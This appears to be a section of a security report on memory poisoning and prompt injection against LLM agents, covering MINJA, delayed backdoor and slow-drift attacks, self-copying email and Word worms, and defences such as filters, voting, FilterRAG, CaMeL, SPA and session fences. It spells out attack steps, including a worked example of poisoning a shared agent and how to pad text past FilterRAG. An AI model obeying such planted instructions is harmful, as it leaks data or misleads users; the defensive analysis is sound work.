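Some attackers can talk to the agent directly. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), which researchers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The attacker submits ordinary queries through the normal interface and has no access to the memory store. The attack harms other people if the agent saves successful exchanges as examples and reuses them for everyone.

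Suppose an employee wants colleagues who ask about pump A to receive the price of pump B. They ask the shared agent about pump A and add a request to reason that pump A's records have moved to pump B's file. The agent writes out this false step and saves the exchange to its memory. The employee then repeats the question, gradually shortening the added request, and the agent keeps producing the false step. Eventually the memory contains what looks like a normal question with normal reasoning. When a colleague asks about pump A, the agent retrieves this exchange and copies the reasoning.

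The attack starts as a direct injection, because the attacker is the person typing. For the colleague, though, the text comes from a third party, much like a planted document. TechRadar reports that MINJA had a success rate of more than 95% for getting entries into memory and more than 70% for the whole attack.

Torres and colleagues consider this kind of attacker impractical because reaching someone else's personal agent would require that person's credentials. Their objection is strong for a private email assistant but weaker for a help desk where hundreds of employees share one agent and its memory.

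The January 2026 paper *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil and colleagues) studies agents that work with electronic health records. As TechRadar reports, it notes that MINJA's rates came from idealised conditions and that researchers know little about how such attacks fare in realistic deployments. The number of genuine memories an agent already has is likely to matter. In document stores, planted passages succeeded less often when they competed with more correct passages, and an agent that recalls only the few closest memories should show a similar effect. A new agent with an almost empty memory would then be the easiest target.

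### When the effect comes many steps later

A test that ends soon after the agent writes the payload to memory can miss a delayed attack. In a study published in *IEEE Access*, Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, the colleague describes the four types they studied: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

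The researchers tracked how the agent's behaviour changed over time, as well as whether each attack succeeded. Under some attacks, the agent appeared to behave normally for much of the interaction. Backdoor triggers, which activate on a particular cue, and slow drift, which changes the agent gradually, could evade step-by-step evaluations. The article compares this to slipping a line into an employee's notebook saying that a certain person's requests have already been approved, which has no effect until that person makes a request.

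The 2,614 is the number of attack sequences studied, not the number that succeeded. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) points out that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice. The study is more useful as a guide to testing. An evaluator who stops once the agent has saved a suspicious entry won't learn what effect the entry has.

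*MemSecBench* (2026) found that most earlier tests simulated, omitted or failed to connect at least one link in the chain from poisoning to retrieval to triggering. A researcher who places a poisoned entry directly in memory, for example, can measure its effect but has assumed that an attacker could write it there.

The same Russian report describes an attack that writes to an agent's memory without a memory tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. The agent summarised each session for future use, and the injected text altered the summary, so the malicious instructions carried over into later sessions.

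### Emails and documents that copy themselves

A private memory usually affects one user. If an agent writes the payload into something other people's agents will read, the attack can spread. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, which they named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They attacked test email assistants that used RAG to draft replies:

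1. The attacker's email arrives and the assistant adds it to its searchable store of mail.
2. A later message causes the assistant to retrieve the email while drafting a reply.
3. The payload makes the model repeat the payload in the reply, along with personal data or spam.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process starts again.

The email requires stricter obedience from the model than an ordinary injection does. The model has to copy the instruction accurately enough for the next model to follow it, and each recipient's assistant has to retrieve it. Cohen and colleagues used models that are now old, and they ran the experiment in a closed environment.

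TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports a more recent proof of concept, by the data scientist Håkon Måløy, that uses Word documents. Instructions hidden in a document make Microsoft 365 Copilot silently alter the file it is drafting and copy the same instructions into the finished version. The next person who uses that file with Copilot can pass them on again. According to CyberInsider, the instructions can spread through both newly generated and edited documents during normal work. Måløy published the attack after 144 days of coordinated disclosure with Microsoft, and it still worked despite several attempts to fix it.

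How far the copies spread depends on the average number of new copies that each one produces. Suppose colleagues use every affected document as a source for four new ones, and Copilot copies the instructions 20% of the time. Each affected document then produces 0.8 more on average, so the chain tends to die out, after an expected total of

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 documents.

If copying works 30% of the time, the average is 1.2 and the number of affected documents can keep growing until they run out of new readers. (The numbers are illustrative, since the reports give no copying rate.)

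A false claim can spread similarly without an instruction to copy it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates agents that keep private memories and publish articles on a shared, searchable web. An honest agent that accepts an invented claim can publish an article supporting it, and another agent may later find that article in a search. The simulation tracks whether agents still believe the claim after those who invented it have withdrawn.

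### Attempts outside research

Companies have already tried to plant text in assistants' memories. In a February post, Microsoft (2026) described links, including "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes an instruction to remember a company as a trusted source or the best supplier. Microsoft reported numerous attempts, and Particle.news' *Microsoft Warns 'Summarize With AI' Links Are Poisoning Assistant Memories* puts the count at more than 50 different prompts from 31 organisations over 60 days.

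These prompts enter the assistant as though the user had typed them, unlike an instruction hidden in a document. The later stages are the same, and a user who clicked the button weeks ago may not connect it with a recommendation today. However, Microsoft counted attempts whether or not an assistant saved anything. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

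Public evidence of the more harmful attacks comes mainly from demonstrations. Das and colleagues list researchers' attacks on the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini, and Måløy's document was a proof of concept. Real attacks of this kind could go unnoticed, because a payload that stays inactive for months would be unusually hard to trace to the email that delivered it.

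## Which defences work against which kind of access

Many defences depend on the attacker having only a certain kind of access. A filter that reads one document at a time works best when that document contains the whole instruction, and a vote among retrieved passages works only while the attacker's passages are outnumbered. If a payload persists after the system has lost the record of which text was untrusted, a rule against acting on untrusted text no longer helps.

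### Filters that read one input at a time

An operator can have a classifier check each piece of outside text before the agent reads it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two ready-made safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The safety model checks the text for attempts to override instructions or introduce malicious behaviour. If it detects one, the agent receives a fixed placeholder instead of the text.

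Ahmed and colleagues point out that a filter on the user's messages can't inspect the documents the system retrieves, so it would miss the clerk's support ticket. Their defence screens the user's message, ranks retrieved text below the operator's rules when it assembles the prompt, and checks the answer before the user sees it. Together, the three layers reduced attack success to 11.3%, compared with about 39% for the best single-layer defence they tested. The median delay was only 61 milliseconds, but the system raised a false alarm on 4.8% of harmless samples.

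Filters are best suited to single-point access, where the classifier can process the whole payload. Even then, an attacker can write a payload to avoid a particular kind of check. Chang and colleagues note that a payload triggered only by a particular request may do nothing in a test like MELON's, which masks the user's task. All 40 of their rewritten payloads were conditional, which probably explains part of MELON's poor result against them.

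A filter's mistakes do more damage when the injected text is persistent. If the classifier is deterministic, a malicious ticket that passes once will pass in all 200 tasks. The operator can correct the mistake later by rescanning the store with a better filter. Rescanning is much less useful for an email that the agent has already obeyed.

### Instructions that look harmless in parts

Complementary payloads can pass such a filter because no single input contains the whole attack. Lee and colleagues required each of their fragments to look harmless or incomplete on its own. In the attack on Devin, a classifier that saw only the first page would have had little to detect. A filter is more likely to catch a cue that tells the agent to find fragments and act on them, because the cue is itself an instruction.

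The operator could instead show the classifier everything the agent has read so far, but the cost grows quickly. If an agent makes 200 tool calls with outputs of equal length, a filter that checks each one separately reads 200 outputs. A filter that rereads the full history after every call reads

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 outputs.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. MAGE keeps a separate safety memory and consults it before each action, while TRACE compresses the history into a numerical representation. Both would be less effective if the compression dropped a fragment that seemed unimportant when the agent read it.

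A monitor can also watch the agent's actions. *AGATE* (2026) uses the term "compositional attack" for an attack that spreads a harmful effect over operations that may each be legitimate, such as reading a file, editing a setting and forwarding a message. To recognise such an attack, the monitor needs to track, from one operation to the next, what the user authorised and where the data came from.

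Another approach marks the boundaries of untrusted text more clearly. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) tested markers that change with every request, so an attacker can't imitate them in advance. A payload split over several messages succeeded in 26 of 30 runs with static markers and 4 of 30 with changing ones. With so few runs, the true success rate against changing markers could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The fragments arrived in messages, so the result may not hold for fragments in separate documents.

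### A vote among the retrieved passages

RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, a method called isolate-then-aggregate. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the model reads the other passages. For some questions, the designers can therefore prove that the final answer will withstand up to a stated number of planted passages among the *k* retrieved.

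A simple version takes a vote. Suppose an employee asks when the pump will arrive, and the system retrieves five passages. Before any attack, three of them give 12 June and two say nothing about the date. The attacker wants the answer to be 3 July. In the worst case, each planted passage pushes out one that gave the correct date:

| Planted passages | Votes for 12 June | Votes for 3 July | No answer | Result |
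|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 June |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 June |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 July |

Each planted passage can take one vote from the correct answer and give one to the false answer, which reduces the lead by two. If the correct answer has *a* votes before the attack and the runner-up has *b*, the result is safe against *m* planted passages when

*a* − *b* > 2*m*.

The lead here is 3, so the vote can withstand one planted passage but not two. If all five passages had given the correct date, it would have withstood two.

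This condition is hard to meet because most of the queries that Zhang and colleagues checked had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. With two relevant passages, a single planted one can force a tie, so a simple vote would guarantee nothing for those queries. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones contain the answer.

Redundant payloads are the natural way to beat a vote. Five planted passages per question, as in PoisonedRAG, would leave the correct answer with hardly any votes. Complementary payloads spread over different passages do much worse, because the model never reads two passages together and so can't combine the fragments. For the same reason, the method does poorly on legitimate questions that need facts from two documents. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of isolating outside text. The system also has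 to run the model once for every passage.

Against a single persistent document, a guarantee has an advantage over a filter that only lowers the odds of a successful attack, because the document may be read many times. If the vote is guaranteed to withstand one planted passage, it will withstand that passage on every reading. The attacker would have to plant more passages, and persistent access may give them plenty of time to do so.

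### Agreement among sources for an action

An action such as paying an invoice has several details that must all be right, so a vote on text doesn't directly protect it. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) checks these details together against several sources. It assumes a limit on how many sources the attacker has corrupted, and allows for sources that copied from one another.

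If the attacker controls at most two independent sources and three agree on a bank account, at least one uncompromised source supports it. But if two of the three took the number from the supplier's website, they count as one source, because the attacker could corrupt both by changing only the website.

In the paper's tests, a realistic injection fooled four of five current models, and an unprotected agent then carried out the fraudulent action in most attacks. The defence allowed no unsafe action, but the defences that relied on trust labels or restricted actions failed against at least one available attack in every simulated setting. *CARI* (2026) warns that defences that look effective against fixed attacks may fail against adaptive ones, so searching for an attack that works is a more demanding test than replaying a standard set.

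The method needs enough independent sources, but many business facts have only one. The supplier may be the only party that knows when the pump left its warehouse. If the clerk falsifies that date, no other source can correct it.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

An operator can also try to remove planted passages after retrieval. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) designed FilterRAG to do this against PoisonedRAG in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They did so partly because defences that combine several answers can fail when planted texts dominate the retrieved context.

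PoisonedRAG's passages have to resemble the question and support the attacker's answer, so they tend to repeat words from both. FilterRAG looks for this repetition:

1. The retriever fetches more passages than the main model needs.
2. A small language model answers the question from each passage separately.
3. The software counts how often words in the passage match words in the question or the small model's answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage.
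4. It discards passages whose score reaches a set threshold, then passes the best *k* of the rest to the main model.

The first step fetches extra passages to replace those that FilterRAG removes. If a system fetched only five passages and all five were planted, it would have none left after filtering.

Suppose a planted ticket has 40 different words, and matching words occur 16 times. Its score is 16/40 = 0.40. A genuine policy page with 120 different words and 18 matches scores 18/120 = 0.15. A threshold of 0.30 would remove the ticket and keep the policy page.

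An attacker who knows the rule could add 40 unrelated words to the ticket, which would halve its score to 0.20. The padding would probably make the ticket less similar to the question, so it might drop out of the search results. The attacker would then need a text that is retrieved, passes the filter and still injects the main model. That may be possible, but it is harder than the original attack.

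The threshold is also hard to choose, because a low one removes genuine passages and a high one lets planted passages through. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, uses a classifier trained on several measurements instead of a single score, including how predictable the text is to a language model. Training it requires examples of planted and clean passages. Edemacu and colleagues tested their methods with five planted texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, and report accuracy close to that of the original RAG systems.

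FilterRAG judges each passage separately, so five similar tickets gain nothing from being in the majority. If one scores too high, the others probably will too. FilterRAG may be less useful against the prompt injections in the clerk's ticket, since an instruction to forward a contract doesn't have to repeat an answer to the employee's question.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Filters and votes are meant to stop planted text from misleading the model. With *information-flow control*, the operator assumes the text might mislead the model and restricts what untrusted text can affect.

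The software gives every value a label for how far it is trusted. Suppose trusted data have an integrity level of 1 and untrusted data have 0. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the lower level:

*I*(combined) = min(*I*₁, *I*₂).

A tool that sends money can require level 1. The employee's request meets that requirement, but a payment instruction from the shipping page doesn't, and neither does a summary based on both. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a second label, for confidentiality, which limits where data can be sent. If a draft quotes a secret contract, the whole draft counts as secret, and the software can refuse to send it outside the company.

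CaMeL adds this kind of control to the Dual LLM pattern, which DualView also builds on. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the quarantined model extracts details such as the delivery date on the shipping page. The program passes the date to the next tool without showing it to the planning model. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and CaMeL checks that record against the policy for each tool. If the shipping page contains an instruction to forward a contract, the program has no step that would do this.

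The number of injection points makes little difference to this defence. Text combined from several untrusted pages is still untrusted, even if the attacker splits an instruction across them or plants false claims in them that support one another.

CaMeL does less to stop an attacker from supplying a false value for an action the agent was already going to take. In one case from AgentDojo, a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment based on a file containing the landlord's notice. The file gives a genuine €100 increase, followed by an injected instruction to change who receives the money. *APEX* (2026) lets the untrusted file supply only the increase and takes the recipient from the existing bank transaction, so the injected account number has no effect. But an attacker who changed €100 to €900 would be altering the one detail the file is allowed to supply.

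Strict controls can also block ordinary work, as CaMeL's low task completion in Chang and colleagues' test showed. The experiments with SPA suggest a likely reason, since SPA's check rejects a tool call if even one argument isn't trusted enough. If the employee asks the assistant to email the customer a delivery date, and the email tool requires trusted input, the check will block the message because the date came from a website.

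### When a stored payload returns as trusted text

A persistent payload can defeat these labels if the agent saves a rule from it and later treats that rule as trusted guidance, as could happen after the Einstein attack on Copilot. Information-flow control would still limit what the document could do in its original session, and Chang and colleagues don't regard the problem as a flaw in that defence itself. They argue that the system also needs controls over what the agent saves and how it reuses it.

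*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) says that poisoning is harder to spot when the agent saves a summary in its own words, because a later check of the wording may find nothing suspicious.

SPA keeps the original label with the stored result. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains the attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent might follow the stored instruction, or it might follow the user's request correctly and pay the attacker's account.

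SPA handles the two risks separately:

1. A planning model reads the request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It sees a description of the stored invoice, such as its format and purpose, but not its contents.
2. The software checks the labels of all the data in the plan. The stored bank account is still untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input can't use it.
3. If the plan passes, the software carries it out exactly. The planning model doesn't see the tools' outputs and can't revise the plan.
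4. The software saves the results with their labels. A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

To test this, Girrens and Wang turned each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into a sequence of two to five requests in which later requests use earlier results. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The task-completion rates below are for runs without an attack:

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, one request | Attack success, one request | Tasks completed, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
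|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| No label checks, and the planner sees stored text | Not applicable | Not applicable | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Attacks almost never worked even without label checks, so the near-zero attack rates are only weak evidence that the checks help. Writing the plan before reading outside text probably provided most of the protection. The label checks also cut task completion by about 24 percentage points for single requests. About 53% of those runs stopped because they failed a label check.

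The test also provides little evidence about persistence. Even when the planner could read the stored text, the attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of delayed injection because it mostly targeted the current tools' outputs. A payload designed to take effect on a later request, like those in *Trojan Hippo*, would be a better test.

The experiment provides good evidence that an agent can reuse stored results without letting its planner read them. When an earlier request had saved a result that a later one needed, the agent retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. SPA's low task completion therefore comes mainly from rules about what the agent may do with untrusted results, not from difficulty finding them.

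The labels also have to be correct from the start, which is a problem for files that people save by hand, like the clerk's delivery schedule. *AgentCap* (2026) likewise says that its own defence can't compensate for a source the operator has wrongly marked as trusted.

### Checking what the agent saves

An operator could inspect text before it enters memory. In the earlier formula for memory attacks, halving the chance that the agent saves the payload would halve the attacker's chance of success. But a check that looks only for commands will miss some harmful entries.

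*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) identifies three ways stored material can affect a later task. It can add instructions, widen the range of data the agent uses, or supply false evidence for a decision. False evidence, such as a note that the supplier has a new bank account, need not contain a command. Even a note with a command may do nothing until a particular subject comes up, so *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* argues that there may be nothing to detect when the agent saves it.

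*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with any check on entry. A safe item and one that leaks data can produce exactly the same evidence at that stage, and then no check can allow the first and reject the second. Its defence makes its decision just before each tool call, when the software can see the proposed recipient, file or amount. In tests on 1,167 paired cases, checking the effects of the call accounted for most of the security gains.

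The strictest rule would prevent anything from an untrusted source from ever affecting an important action, but it would also block legitimate information, such as a colleague's new address. Girrens and Wang suggest letting the system raise the trust level of a value after a specific check. For instance, the user could confirm the new address without approving the rest of the email it came from.

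### Confining what combined information can do

An agent can pass every permission check and still cause harm. It may be allowed to read a contract, summarise text and email a supplier, but sending that supplier a summary of a rival's contract would be a serious leak. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this *permission laundering* in *ChainCaps*.

Their solution attaches to each value a list of the places it may go. When the agent combines two values, the result may go only to places on both lists:

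*B*(combined) = *B*₁ ∩ *B*₂.

For example, the contract may go only to the employee and the company's document store, while the shipping page may also go to the supplier. A draft based on both may therefore go to the employee or the document store, but not the supplier. Adding a third source can shorten the list of allowed destinations but never lengthen it, so an attacker gains no new destinations by controlling more injection points.

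Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to data movements their software can detect, and they assume the tool descriptions are correct. Some leaks don't involve copying data. For example, an agent might read a contract and email the supplier "yes" if the rival's price is lower and "no" if it isn't. SPA covers this case within its plans by treating any step that depends on a condition as if it used the data in that condition.

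Another way to limit the damage is to set the agent's permissions before it reads anything from outside. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), ordinary software does this by turning the user's request into a fixed set of permissions. Planted text can still cause the model to propose a harmful action, but can't give it permission to carry the action out. If the task needs an action outside those permissions, the user can approve that one action.

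*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that permissions should last only as long as the current task. This is useful against persistent payloads. If an employee's assistant had permission to send contracts last week, a ticket containing injected instructions can't use that permission this week. The ticket can still exploit whatever the current task allows.

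A stricter option is to withdraw risky tools the first time the agent reads untrusted text and return them only in a new session. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) calls this a session fence. The planted text stays in the prompt, so *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) requires the restriction to last until a new session starts. The agent loses the same tools whether the attacker has one injection point or ten, because the first untrusted text triggers the fence. The drawback is that after reading the supplier's email, an assistant can't send the customer a reply in the same session.

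A new session clears the prompt but may not clear memory. If the agent saved the clerk's instruction as a note, the system should treat loading that note as another untrusted read. Otherwise, the note could enter a session in which all the tools are available again.

Limits on tool arguments can also help, though an approved action may still be harmful. A list of permitted payees would stop an injection from sending money to a new account, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* notes that it wouldn't stop a second payment to a company already on the list.

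These measures can be combined. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences for multi-agent systems and reported that overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Cleaning text as it passed between agents reduced indirect injections by 78%. Signing messages and tracking their sources reduced injections from one agent to another by 91%, and giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated attacks that gained extra privileges. A signature is not enough by itself, because an honest agent may sign a message based on the clerk's ticket.

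### Cleaning up persistent text

If the defences fail and somebody discovers a planted document, cleanup involves more than deleting the file. The text needs to be removed from the original source before the index is cleaned, because text left in the source can be indexed again.

1. **Find the item.** The operator identifies the document or memory entry and keeps a copy, with its version history and the relevant logs. The copy helps in searching for reworded versions.
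2. **Remove it from the source.** This may be a shared folder, a ticket system or an outside web page that the company scrapes. If the company can't edit the page, it can block further imports.
3. **Remove it from the index and caches.** The operator deletes the document's chunks and vectors and any saved search results or answers that contain its text, then repeats the searches that used to return it.
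4. **Trace the sessions that read it.** The operator lists those sessions and everything they wrote, then looks for sessions that read any of that material. The search continues until it finds nothing new.
5. **Undo what those sessions wrote.** This can mean deleting memories, correcting documents and restoring settings. The company can't recall an email that has reached an outsider, but it can replace a leaked password or warn the people affected.

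Suppose 40 sessions retrieved the clerk's ticket, and five of them saved notes that another 12 sessions later read. The operator has 52 sessions to check, although the ticket appears in only 40. Many of them may have ignored the instruction, but a list of sessions that contained the text doesn't show which ones followed it.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The success of the first step depends heavily on the payload, since Zhang and colleagues' detector found most planted instructions but few of CorruptRAG's false passages. The ConfusedPilot tests timed removal from the source and the index, but only in Copilot. For the last step, the CoSnitch flaw suggests that ending a user's sessions may leave planted memories in place.

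SPA stores each result with a label and a record of the request that produced it, which would help with tracing. Girrens and Wang tested whether later requests could find stored results and whether attacks succeeded. Their results don't measure how completely an operator could remove a payload and everything derived from it.

### Access and defences compared

| Defence | One point, one task | Several points, one task | Persistent access | Main cost |
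|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on each input | Sees the whole payload, but subtle wording can pass | Can miss complementary payloads | A missed item keeps passing until a better filter finds it | False alarms and, with some filters, many lost tasks |
| Monitor that follows the whole task | Can compare the payload with the user's request | Can connect fragments | Needs records from earlier sessions | More text to store and check |
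| Vote among separate answers | Withstands one planted passage if the correct answer leads by more than two votes | Keeps fragments apart, but enough redundant copies win | Rereading one document doesn't weaken it, but new copies do | One model run per passage, and trouble combining facts |
| FilterRAG | Removes passages that repeat the question and answer too densely | Extra copies give no advantage | Applies at every search, but an attacker may learn to avoid it | One small-model run per passage fetched |
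| CaMeL | Keeps outside instructions away from the planning model | The same protection, however many sources | Fails if stored text returns as trusted | Many legitimate tasks fail |
| SPA | Also checks the plan before any tool runs | The same protection, however many sources | Stored text keeps its label, though tests of delayed attacks are weak | Completes 24–27 percentage points fewer tasks than without label checks |
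| Limits on permissions and destinations | Restrict the harm | More sources can't add permissions | Short-lived permissions deny the payload earlier powers | Unplanned actions need approval |
| Session fence | Withdraws risky tools at the first untrusted read | The same protection, however many sources | Works only if loading saved untrusted text triggers it again | The agent can't read outside text and then act on it |
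| Clean-up | Too late if the first reading succeeded | Must find every source | Cuts the number of future readings | Staff time and detailed records |
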